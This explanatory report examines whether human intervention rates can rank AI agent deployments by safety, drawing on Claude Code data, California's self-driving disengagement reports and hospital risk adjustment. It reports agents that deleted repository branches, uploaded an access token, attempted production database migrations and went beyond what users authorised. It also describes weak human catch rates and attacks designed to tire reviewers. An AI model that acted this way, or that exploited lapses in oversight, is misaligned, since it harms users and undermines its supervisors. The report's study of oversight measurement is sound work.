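# Comparing how often humans intervene in AI agents across different deployments

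## What an intervention rate is and why people want to compare it

An *intervention rate* is the number of times people intervene in an AI agent's work, divided by a stated amount of the agent's activity. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, uses nearly the same definition. An *intervention* is a human act that refuses, corrects, stops, takes over or reverses something the agent does. People who buy, run or regulate agents would like to use intervention rates to judge how safe agents are. If supervisors at one company have to stop their agent ten times as often as supervisors at another, the first company's agent looks more dangerous.

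A human can intervene in the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when it asks for permission to run a command. Suppose a programmer has asked it to fix a bug, and it is about to run the project's tests. In Manual mode, it first stops and shows a prompt. The example in Anthropic's documentation, as of November 2026, contains the command `npm test` (which runs a JavaScript project's tests), a short description of its purpose, and the question whether to proceed. The programmer can answer yes; yes, and don't ask again for this kind of command; yes, and switch to a mode with fewer prompts; or no. A "no" without a comment ends the agent's turn. If the programmer adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason for the refusal and keeps working.

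Both "no" answers count as interventions. None of the three kinds of "yes" does, but two of them affect later counts. When a user chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that lets future sessions anywhere in that repository run the command without asking, so users have no prompt to refuse.

Refusing a test run matters little, but other refusals matter more because they stop the harmful actions that supervisors are there to prevent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour: an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted to run migrations, which change a database's structure, against a production database.

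A *deployment* is one agent in use in one setting, with its tasks, users, permissions and supervisors. The same software can therefore appear in thousands of deployments that have little in common. Claude Code, for example, offers several kinds of supervision. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, in Manual mode the user must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, while in auto mode a second AI model reviews actions instead. In recent versions, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode unless a setting changes the default. Two teams using the same agent for the same work can thus have different numbers of chances to reject an action.

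### The published formulas

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of how researchers build and evaluate agents, lists the human intervention rate under "Safety and compliance", beside the rate at which an agent violates policy. Xu describes it as how often a supervisor must step in, and gives two versions:

$$\text{InterventionRate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i \qquad\qquad \text{InterventionsPerStep} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}$$

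N is the number of tasks, and T<sub>i</sub> is the number of steps the agent takes in task i. The natural reading is that h<sub>i</sub> is 1 if a supervisor intervened during task i and 0 otherwise, and that H<sub>i</sub> is the number of interventions in that task. On that reading, the formula on the left gives the share of tasks with an intervention, and the one on the right gives interventions per step.

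The same interventions can produce very different rates depending on whether the rate is measured by task or by step. Suppose an agent does four tasks, of 10, 10, 20 and 60 steps. Its supervisor doesn't intervene in the two 10-step tasks, but intervenes once in the 20-step task and four times in the 60-step task. The rate is 50 percent by task, because two of the four tasks had an intervention, and 5 percent by step, because there were five interventions in 100 steps.

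Xu counts manual approval as an intervention, along with correction and rollback (undoing what the agent did). This report does not count approvals, since the agent then does exactly what it proposed. When Claude Code still asked for approval by default, Anthropic found that users accepted 93 percent of the prompts. The intervention rate for answered prompts would therefore be 100 percent if approvals counted and about 7 percent if they did not.

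Xu wrote the formulas for benchmarks, where every agent faces the same fixed list of N tasks. A difference between two agents' rates therefore cannot come from one having easier tasks. In deployments, users choose the tasks, and the formulas have no term for how those tasks differ. Xu does ask evaluators to report deployment assumptions and resource limits alongside the incident figures, but only for agents that run on local devices or control physical equipment.

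*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026), a compendium of agent metrics, repeats both formulas in a table of safety metrics and credits them to Xu. The intervention rate is the only metric in the table that counts what people did. The rest measure the agent's behavior: compliance with set constraints, severity of harm, risk (computed from compliance and severity), and the policy violation rate. The table appears in the chapter on autonomy, after several scales that grade agents by how much they involve the user. On such scales, a low intervention rate would simply mean that the agent works more independently.

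### Describing, tracking and ranking

Much of the research that reports such a rate uses it only to describe how people and agents share the work. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 397 tasks that agents carry out with simulated human participants, defines its human intervention rate as the share of all steps that the human takes. It groups that figure with measures of collaboration and scores safety separately. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) treats each unbroken stretch of human control as one intervention. For each user, it computes how often interventions occur, how many steps the human takes per agent step, and how often control returns to the agent afterwards. Such descriptions can be useful even if nobody decides whether a high number is good. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), AI models that screened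 material for safety passed between 45 and 94 of 828 test examples to a person for a second opinion, and a reviewer needed about 53 seconds to assess one reference. A manager can use figures like these to work out how many reviewers to hire.

Other people follow the rate within one deployment over time. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Much stays the same in a comparison like this, because the company and the product don't change and the workforce changes only gradually. Even so, the fall alone would be hard to interpret, since staff might have needed to correct the agent less or might have watched it less closely. Anthropic bases its more favourable reading on the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks, which doubled over the same months, as judged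 by Claude itself. That is decent evidence that the agent became more useful, but weaker evidence about safety, since an agent can finish a task and do something reckless on the way.

The most ambitious use of intervention rates is to rank deployments by safety, and the question here is whether they can support such a ranking. A buyer or an insurer would want one, but serious harm from agents is probably too rare in most deployments to compare directly. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls that Anthropic drew from its customers' traffic in late 2025 and early 2026, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible, and few of those will have hurt anyone. Interventions are far more common, and the software often logs them already.

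Published figures also make deployments look easier to rank than they are. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026), radiologists in a study of more than 32,000 scans overrode an AI tool in about 2 percent of cases. Claude Code users declined about 7 percent of permission prompts. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, new Claude Code users interrupted it in 5 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) and experienced users in around 9 percent. A ranking by these rates alone would put radiology first, as the safest, and experienced Claude Code users last.

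The rates in the column can't be compared with one another, because their denominators are scans, prompts and turns, and the radiology tool is not an agent in the sense used here. The two per-turn figures share a denominator and a product, but they don't suggest that the agent behaves worse for experienced users, who interrupt it more often. Anthropic explains the gap by a change in how people supervise. New users tend to approve each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and interrupt when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks.

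People who work on oversight disagree about whether a higher or lower intervention rate is better. Xu lists interventions alongside policy violations, which suggests that fewer is better. The vendor LatticeFlow AI, in a set of controls for organisations that use agents, recommends tracking how often people override the system because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, similarly warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that people over-trust automated systems that have performed reliably in the past, and it advises organisations to audit whether human approvals work. A low rate of requests for help was also ambiguous in the study of safety-screening models. OpenAI's GPT-4o asked for a person's opinion less often than its o4-mini did, and the researchers could not tell whether GPT-4o judged better or was overconfident.

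Agents can be less safe when humans intervene less, as a small experiment in *HAS-Bench* shows. On 35 tasks with actions that needed a person's authorisation, the researchers ran agents alone, with no human involvement, and then with a simulated human partner. Adding the partner raised the share of tasks completed without an unauthorised action by 26.9 percentage points on average. Some of this increase follows from the definition, because an agent with nobody to ask can never obtain an authorisation.

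### The precedent of hospital death rates

Medicine has faced a similar problem. American states and regions have published report cards that compare hospitals by how many of their patients die, but the raw comparison is unfair. A hospital that accepts the sickest patients can lose more patients than one that sends them elsewhere, even if its doctors are better. The mixture of easy, hard, harmless and risky cases that a hospital or a deployment handles is its *case mix*.

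Agents show the same pattern. In *HAS-Bench*, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and the same kind of simulated partner throughout, the human share of steps ranged from 20 percent on research tasks to 52 percent on bargaining tasks. In deployments, the operator also affects the mix of tasks by deciding which ones the agent may handle. IMDA describes Dayos, an automation company that sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and how feasible human review was. Its agent handles the mildest 60 percent, such as password resets, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval to act on another 30 percent, and it does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which includes security changes. A company that also gave its agent that 10 percent could easily record more interventions with an equally good agent.

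Hospitals usually account for differences between their patients with an *observed-to-expected ratio*, which divides the number of deaths that occurred by the number predicted from the case mix and average rates. A ratio above 1 means more patients died than expected given their condition. For agents, the calculation would also need a count of *exposure*, the amount of agent activity in which an intervention could have occurred, measured in tasks, actions or hours. Exposure is less obvious for an agent than for a hospital, which can count admissions. Claude Code, for example, runs many read-only commands without showing a prompt, even in Manual mode.

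Hospitals and companies that run AI agents both supply the data used to judge them. A hospital's own staff write the records from which analysts estimate how ill its patients were, so the hospital influences its own expected figure. Companies that run agents hold the logs and usually decide what to record as an intervention. California's disengagement reports also relied on companies to count how often a test car or its safety driver switched off the self-driving mode. A hospital with a poor score may lose patients and reputation, and a vendor with a poor intervention rate may lose contracts, so whoever keeps the records has a reason to make them look favourable.

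Adjusting for how ill patients are does not guarantee a reliable comparison of hospitals. In *The Risks of Risk Adjustment*, Iezzoni (1997) called adjustment essential before any such comparison but found that the results varied with the measure of illness used. She examined competing commercial measures using one database of about 47,000 adults admitted for heart attack, bypass surgery, pneumonia or stroke. The measures frequently disagreed about which hospitals had unusually high or low death rates, and the adjusted results often agreed better with the raw death rates than with one another. Iezzoni concluded that adjusted death rates alone were unlikely to isolate differences in quality.

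Comparing agents by intervention rate is even harder than comparing hospitals by death rate, because an intervention is a supervisor's decision. If supervisors stop looking at the agent, there will be no interventions however it behaves, whereas a hospital doesn't reduce deaths by no longer examining its patients. The intervention rate depends on how many errors the agent makes, how many of them supervisors catch, and how often supervisors step in unnecessarily.

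In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions, so the user sees few prompts and has few to refuse. Anthropic tested this reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and it let 17 percent of them through. Anthropic describes the mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks altogether, but arguably a step backwards for people who had been reviewing every action with care. The first group is safer, even though they had no prompts to refuse before the change and have few now. The careful reviewers will refuse far fewer prompts than before and may well be less safe.

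## How California compared self-driving cars by human takeovers, and why it stopped

From 2014 until 2026, companies that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads had to tell the state how often their cars left self-driving mode because of a failure or a danger. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote the rule and published the reports. Journalists and campaigners used them to rank the companies, much as a buyer might now want to rank deployments of an AI agent.

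Companies reported total *disengagements*, which included those by the car itself and those by its safety driver, who sits at the wheel ready to take over. Only the driver's takeovers are human interventions.

### What companies had to report

Companies had to report only some disengagements. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, required a report if the car had detected a failure of its self-driving technology, or if safety required the driver to take control immediately. Companies did not have to report a driver taking over only to park at the end of a shift. For cars with nobody at the wheel, they also had to report any disengagement needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

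Companies reported their disengagements once a year, for the twelve months to the end of November. For each one, they had to give the type of road, who or what had initiated it, and the facts that caused it, in language a non-technical person could follow. They also had to report how many miles each car had driven itself each month, but they did not have to split those miles by type of road. A reader could therefore count a company's disengagements on city streets but not calculate how many it had per mile driven there.

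Companies had to use considerable judgement to decide which takeovers were "required" for safety. Waymo (2016), which grew out of Google's self-driving project, said in its filing for that year that its drivers took over whenever they had any doubt about continuing, and sometimes only to make the ride smoother. These takeovers, together with routine handovers by the software, took its cars out of self-driving mode many thousands of times a year. Engineers replayed the drivers' takeovers in a simulator to predict what the car and surrounding traffic would have done if the driver had not acted, and used the results to identify the takeovers that mattered for safety. After this review, Waymo reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles.

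That was 0.20 disengagements per 1,000 miles, down from 0.80 the year before. Nearly all of the fall came from failures that the cars detected themselves, which dropped from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles. Takeovers that Waymo judged necessary for safety fell only from 0.16 to 0.13.

### How the press turned the reports into a ranking

*Miles per disengagement* is a company's miles divided by its disengagements. It is the inverse of an intervention rate, so a higher number looks better. Waymo's figure for 2016 was about 5,100 miles.

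Harris (2017), in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, counted 2,578 disengagements across nine companies in the 2016 reports, which Harris described as a car failing about every three hours. None led to an accident. Harris also compared Waymo with the car-parts maker Bosch, which had reported more than 1,400 disengagements in 983 miles, a rate over 7,000 times Waymo's. Harris warned against concluding that Waymo's cars were thousands of times safer, because each company counted disengagements differently.

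People kept ranking companies despite such warnings. Claims Journal (2020) reported that in 2019 Waymo's cars averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and those of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, averaged 12,221. Apple's average rose from about one mile to 118 in a single year, while the company sharply cut its test miles. Better software could explain this, but so could easier tests or a different way of counting. The DMV's spokesman said at the time that the reports were not intended for comparing companies. The department repeated this when it published the 2025 figures in February 2026, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The campaign group Consumer Watchdog still compared companies on those figures in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026), using miles per disengagement to argue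 that the vehicle developer Nuro was not ready to carry passengers.

The table gives some of the published figures. The 2017 rows come from *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (Bigelow, 2018). Each reporting year ends in November.

| Reporting year | Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
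| 2016 | Waymo | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 | Waymo |
| 2016 | Bosch | 983 | over 1,400 | 0.7 | Harris |
| 2017 | Waymo | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 | Bigelow |
| 2017 | Cruise | 131,676 | 105 | 1,254 | Bigelow |
| 2017 | Mercedes-Benz | 1,088 | 842 | 1.3 | Bigelow |
| 2025 | Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | Consumer Watchdog |
| 2025 | Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | Consumer Watchdog |
| 2025 | Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | Consumer Watchdog |

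### What the rankings left out

A ranking by miles per disengagement treats every disengagement as equally serious. Waymo calculated that nine of its disengagements in 2016 would have ended with the car hitting an obstacle or another road user if the driver had done nothing. In 2015 there were 13, over two-thirds of the distance. The rate of these likely collisions per mile therefore fell by a little more than half, while the rate of all disengagements fell by 75 percent. The count of likely collisions is closer to what the public cares about, but it came from Waymo's own simulator.

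Companies also tested for different purposes. Bosch told Bigelow that it used its three cars in California to develop systems it did not plan to sell soon, and that its engineers sought out unusual situations. Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles for 2016, nearly all from four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming of a promotional video. Mercedes-Benz had a very poor rate of 1.3 miles per disengagement, but the research firm Navigant ranked its parent company Daimler, together with Bosch, third among developers of self-driving cars at the time.

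Cruise's record for 2017 is the clearest sign that comparing companies by disengagements could give a different result from comparing them by crashes. Its cars drove 26 percent of all reported miles but were in 21 of the 27 crashes. Waymo's cars drove more than twice as far and were in four. Per mile, Cruise had about 14 times as many crashes as Waymo but only four and a half times as many disengagements, and in September and October it reported more crashes than disengagements. In the last three months of the reporting year, Cruise averaged 5,224 miles per disengagement, almost the same as Waymo's average for the whole year, so a ranking based on those figures would have rated the two companies about equally.

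The crash figures do not show which car was safer either. Cruise pointed out that it tested almost entirely in San Francisco, where traffic is difficult. Other drivers also cause many of the crashes that involve test cars. The law firm Fenwick (2020) found that in almost all the collisions reported in the first part of 2020, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. California usually blames the driver behind, but a test car can help cause such a crash by braking abruptly for no good reason, and this can happen without the safety driver taking over.

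A few companies could also dominate the statewide total. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2024), Khan, LeMaster and Najm of the US Department of Transportation describe an earlier analysis of test cars in California. It found that the cars disengaged 159,840 times in 3.7 million miles between September 2014 and November 2018, or about 4.4 times per 100 miles. Two companies accounted for roughly 147,000 of these disengagements, and they described every human-initiated one only as "operator takeover". They had presumably reported takeovers that Waymo would have filtered out, so the statewide average reflected their reporting habits more than the state of self-driving technology.

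The largest gap in the reports came when companies began to carry paying passengers. This required a deployment permit, and companies did not have to report disengagements on trips made under that permit. Reported test miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, in its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), attributed the drop to Waymo's likely shift from testing to commercial service. Cruise probably contributed too, since the state revoked its driverless permits in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

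Test miles passed 9 million again in 2025, but by then the disengagement reports covered only a small part of the driving. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). All companies together reported about 23 million test miles for the 2023 through 2025 reporting years, so most of Waymo's driving must have fallen outside the reports.

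### The companies' objections, and the reply

Companies that filed the reports were among the harshest critics of the figures in them. Waymo said the figures gave no relevant insight into its technology and did not distinguish it from competitors' technology. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, called it a myth that disengagements meaningfully signal whether a car is ready for commercial use.

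One of their complaints was that the count depended on the driver's discretion. Waymo wanted its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and it told the DMV that its aim in testing was to gather data safely, not to minimise disengagements. A company with a worse car could report fewer disengagements if its drivers were less quick to take over. Khan and colleagues' study of the 2022 and 2023 reports supports this complaint. It found that humans initiated an average of 86 percent of disengagements, some purely out of caution.

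The comparison was also unfair because companies drove on different roads. A car has far fewer chances to go wrong in a mile on an empty highway than in a mile in central San Francisco, but the DMV made no adjustment for this. Hospitals face the same problem, called case mix, when they compare death rates. Cruise had good reason to object, since it did about 95 percent of its California driving in San Francisco in 2017. That also makes its progress that year more credible. Its miles per disengagement rose from 395 in the first three months to 5,224 in the last three, and a move to quiet suburbs could explain little of that improvement, though Cruise could still have chosen easier streets or hours within the city.

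The companies also argued that the reports rewarded easy driving. Fenwick noted that a useful test with many safe disengagements would make a company look less ready than its competitors, and that some companies accused others of choosing easier miles over time to appear to be improving. Chris Urmson, the head of the self-driving company Aurora, said that if the company or the public judges a car by its disengagement rate, safety drivers may feel pressure to leave self-driving mode off near difficult spots, which avoids both the disengagement and the hard mile. He described this as a likely incentive, not as something observed at a particular company, and outsiders could not have detected it from the reports.

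Defenders of the reports mostly accepted these faults but replied that the public had nothing better. Claims Journal called the disengagement data the only standardised measure of the technology available to the public in the United States, and Bigelow, after listing many caveats, judged it "perhaps the best one we've got". Arizona, Nevada and Michigan also hosted tests but did not require comparable figures.

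Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, thought some of the companies' objections were valid and others disingenuous, because the companies were not adequately explaining their disengagements. His criticism is fair, since the rule required each company to describe the facts behind its disengagements, including traffic and weather, and companies could have used those descriptions to supply much of the context they said was missing. Few did so in any detail. According to Khan and colleagues, only 4 percent of the reports for 2022 and 2023 contained distinct descriptions. The DMV shares the blame, since it gave companies no standard list of causes. Even with better descriptions and a standard list, the reports would still have lacked miles by type of road.

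### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026 the DMV announced that it had adopted new rules, some effective immediately and others over the following months (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules ended disengagement reporting and instead require companies to report the events in the table below, along with their crashes.

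| Measure | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving | Testing with a driver; commercial service |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing; commercial service |
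| Hard braking | The car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more | All testing |
| Miles travelled | Total distance | All testing; commercial service |

In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the California DMV said it dropped disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department described the old rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation of self-driving mode, including routine and precautionary ones. According to its earlier *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), the replacement came from people who commented on the draft rules. They had asked for reports of system failures instead, so that companies wouldn't have to report routine deactivations.

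The old reporting rule was narrower than the DMV now says it was. The California Code of Regulations required manufacturers to report only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety, and the Assembly's overview gives the same definition. When the DMV adopted this definition, it said it wanted to make sure "manufacturers are not reporting each common or routine disengagement". Waymo quoted that passage in its 2016 filing to justify leaving out most of its takeovers.

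The department's description fits what some companies filed. Khan and colleagues found precautionary takeovers among the reports, and Fenwick found companies reporting "planned" disengagements. So the problem was that companies applied a narrow rule in different ways. The DMV could have tried to fix this with stricter guidance on what to count, as some critics had suggested, but that would not have addressed the differences between roads.

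SFCTA wanted to keep the measure and improve it. In its *Feedback on Proposed Regulations for the Testing and Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), it asked the DMV to require disengagement rates for commercial service as well as testing, with miles broken down by area, road type and time of day. It also objected that the draft did not appear to require commercial services to report any mileage. The final rules do require this, which closes one of the worst gaps in the old system. However, the Assembly describes the figure as total miles, which would not show whether a fleet drove mainly on quiet roads.

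The new measures depend less on a safety driver's caution. For example, a car's instruments can detect when it brakes harder than a fixed threshold. This measure also addresses the crashes that disengagements missed. According to the Assembly's overview, research found that 58 percent of the self-driving-car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, and federal regulators investigated Cruise for inappropriate hard braking after several such collisions. They closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. Hard braking can still be the right response to a child running into the road, so companies must also report what kind of object the car was braking for.

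System failures leave more room for argument because a company must still decide why its driver took over. Khan and colleagues found that faulty prediction, such as misjudging where another road user would go, was the largest category of disengagements with a known cause in 2022 and 2023, at about 24 percent. If a driver takes over because the software has misjudged a cyclist while every component is working normally, the company could say that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV could answer that the definition also covers degraded performance. Until the DMV settles cases like this, two companies with the same record on the road could again report different numbers.

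### The question seven companies would not answer

A car without a safety driver may still get help from people. Commercial services employ remote staff whom a car can contact when it cannot proceed or its software has low confidence in how to. They usually answer a question or approve a plan and leave the steering and braking to the car's software. None of California's new measures counts this help. A car that stops, receives advice and drives on by itself does not meet the definition of an immobilisation, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it.

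In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) 14 questions about their remote staff, including how often the staff intervene. All seven refused to disclose the frequency, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Most were willing to answer other questions, such as how long messages take to travel between car and staff.

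Markey wanted the number because frequent help from remote staff would mean that the cars still rely heavily on people and are less autonomous than their makers claim. His office also argued that lawmakers, regulators and the public need the figure to understand the risks, and that companies that make bold claims about safety owe it to the public. The office considered Tesla's refusal especially worrying because Tesla's remote staff can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

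The figure would measure autonomy better than safety. Even Markey (2026), in a letter asking the federal road-safety regulator to investigate, wrote that remote assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. A car that often asks for help may drive poorly, or it may be cautious and ask before taking a risk. The help can also be wrong. The companies had assured Markey that their cars would disregard dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A simple count of remote assists would not distinguish that exchange from one in which the assistant had correctly told the car to wait.

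## Separate the agent's errors from the supervisor's attention

An intervention rate depends on both how often the agent makes errors and how closely its supervisors watch. Writing the rate as a sum makes it possible to separate the two.

### The rate as a sum

Call an action *unsafe* if a careful supervisor who knew all the facts would have stopped it, and let p be the share of the agent's actions that are unsafe. The *catch rate*, s, is the share of unsafe actions that supervisors stop or correct. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of safe actions in which they intervene anyway. Out of N actions, pN are unsafe, and supervisors intervene in psN of them. The other (1 − p)N are safe, and supervisors intervene in (1 − p)fN of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the intervention rate, r:

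$$r = ps + (1-p)f$$

Most of the harm comes from *escaped errors*, which are unsafe actions that no supervisor stopped or corrected. They make up p(1 − s) of all actions, but they add nothing to the intervention rate because nobody intervened in them.

The equation assumes at most one intervention per action and treats all unsafe actions as equally bad. It also counts some sensible interruptions as false alarms. When Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code by reason, 17 percent came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 5 percent from users who had changed their requirements. Those users made no mistake, but the equation counts their interruptions in f unless the agent was also doing something unsafe.

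### Two invented deployments with the same rate

Suppose that two deployments, A and B, each record 10,000 actions. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions (p) | 100 (1%) | 400 (4%) |
| Unsafe actions stopped (s) | 80 (80%) | 56 (14%) |
| Safe actions interrupted (f) | about 50 (0.5%) | 72 (0.75%) |
| All interventions | about 130 | 128 |
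| Intervention rate (r) | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Escaped errors | 20 | 344 |

A buyer who saw only the rates would think the two deployments equally safe, although 17 times as many errors escape in B.

B's operator could train its supervisors to catch 80 percent of unsafe actions, as A's do. If their false-alarm rate stays the same, escaped errors fall from 344 to 80 and the intervention rate rises to 3.9 percent. The operator could instead keep its inattentive supervisors and switch to an agent as good as A's, which would reduce escaped errors to 86 and the intervention rate to 0.9 percent. The two changes prevent almost the same number of errors, but training the supervisors triples the intervention rate, while switching agents cuts it by nearly a third.

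This explains much of the disagreement about whether a low rate is good. People who see it as good news assume that supervisors are equally attentive everywhere. LatticeFlow AI's warning that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping makes sense if the agents are about equally good and the supervisors differ in how closely they pay attention. Real deployments usually differ in both agent quality and supervisor attention.

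### How often people catch a dangerous command

B's low catch rate is close to one that Anthropic measured. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a *seeded test*, a harmless imitation of an unsafe action shown to supervisors to measure their catch rate. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran if they did.

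Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 percent, while an automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' catch rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Such a fall would make an intervention rate look better while letting more errors through. Suppose an agent took 10,000 actions and 4 percent were unsafe. Supervisors with a 17 percent catch rate would stop 68 unsafe actions and miss 332. With a 5 percent catch rate, they would stop 20 and miss 380.

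With so many testers, chance could plausibly have moved the overall figure by only about two percentage points, and the setting matters more. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so they may have been less careful than people at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The command was also clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes can look routine. It is hard to say which of these effects is largest.

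The decline within sessions is less certain than the overall figure. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If the position depended on how many prompts a tester got through, testers who approved quickly would have been more likely to see the dangerous prompt late in the session, and tiredness would explain less of the difference.

Anthropic also published no false-alarm rate for the testers, so a tester who refused every prompt would have scored perfectly. The company had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the experiment to justify making its automated check the default. The experiment is good evidence that people who nominally review every action can miss most of the dangerous ones, but weaker evidence for any particular catch rate among Claude Code's users.

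People caught far more in another 2026 experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and personal errands. They approved or refused each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and refused about 6 percent of the actions the tasks required.

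Staying alert was easier for Yan's participants, who saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of the actions. Even so, their catch rate varied greatly between actions. They refused 79 percent of the time when the action was posting publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12 percent when it was calling the airport to confirm a flight. A deployment's catch rate is therefore an average over the kinds of error its agent makes. If the agent starts to make subtler errors, the catch rate can fall even though the same people are watching just as carefully.

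### What a 97 percent approval rate can mean

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. The company's earlier figure was 93 percent. Anthropic takes such a high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex.

The approval rate alone cannot establish that users click reflexively. If 3 percent of prompts were for unsafe commands, and users refused exactly those, they would also approve 97 percent. Evidence of reflexive clicking has to come from elsewhere, such as the experiment with the testers.

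Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they push back when they read closely. But a plan contains many choices that a user might want to make differently, most of them unrelated to safety, so users would probably reject more plans than prompts even if they read both with equal care.

Other researchers also doubt that approvals mean much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that users who get used to confirmation prompts begin to approve actions without scrutiny. It also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers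 out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Such attacks would make intervention rates especially misleading, because they could raise the share of unsafe actions (p) and lower the catch rate (s) at the same time. Suppose an attack raises p from 1 to 4 percent and lowers s from 40 to 10 percent. Supervisors would stop 40 unsafe actions per 10,000 actions both before and during the attack, but the number they missed would rise from 60 to 360. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the intervention rate would barely change.

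### How supervision changes with experience

Over many months, users also change how they supervise. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users.

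Anthropic suggests that experienced users may be monitoring actively and have a better sense of when to intervene, which would mean a higher catch rate. Besides harder tasks, the product may explain part of the rise, because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, which steered newcomers towards prompts. Selection may also contribute, because people who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, and they may have supervised differently from the start.

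The interruption figures also cover only one kind of supervision. A new user who refuses a command at a prompt has intervened, but this does not count as an interruption. The two published trends therefore do not show whether the total intervention rate rose or fell with experience.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes from the same data that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. That seems a fair description of what users do, but the new form may protect them less against some errors. A user who refuses a prompt prevents the action, whereas a user who interrupts an agent with automatic approval usually does so after it has begun to act. Interrupting at that point is often good enough for a bad file edit, which the user can undo, but it may be too late for a deleted database.

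### Working back to the agent's error rate

An operator who knew how its supervisors behave could use the equation in reverse. The right-hand side can be rewritten as f + p(s − f), and solving for p gives:

$$p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978, and use it to estimate how many people have a disease when the test for it is sometimes wrong. In their terms, s is the test's sensitivity and 1 − f is its specificity.

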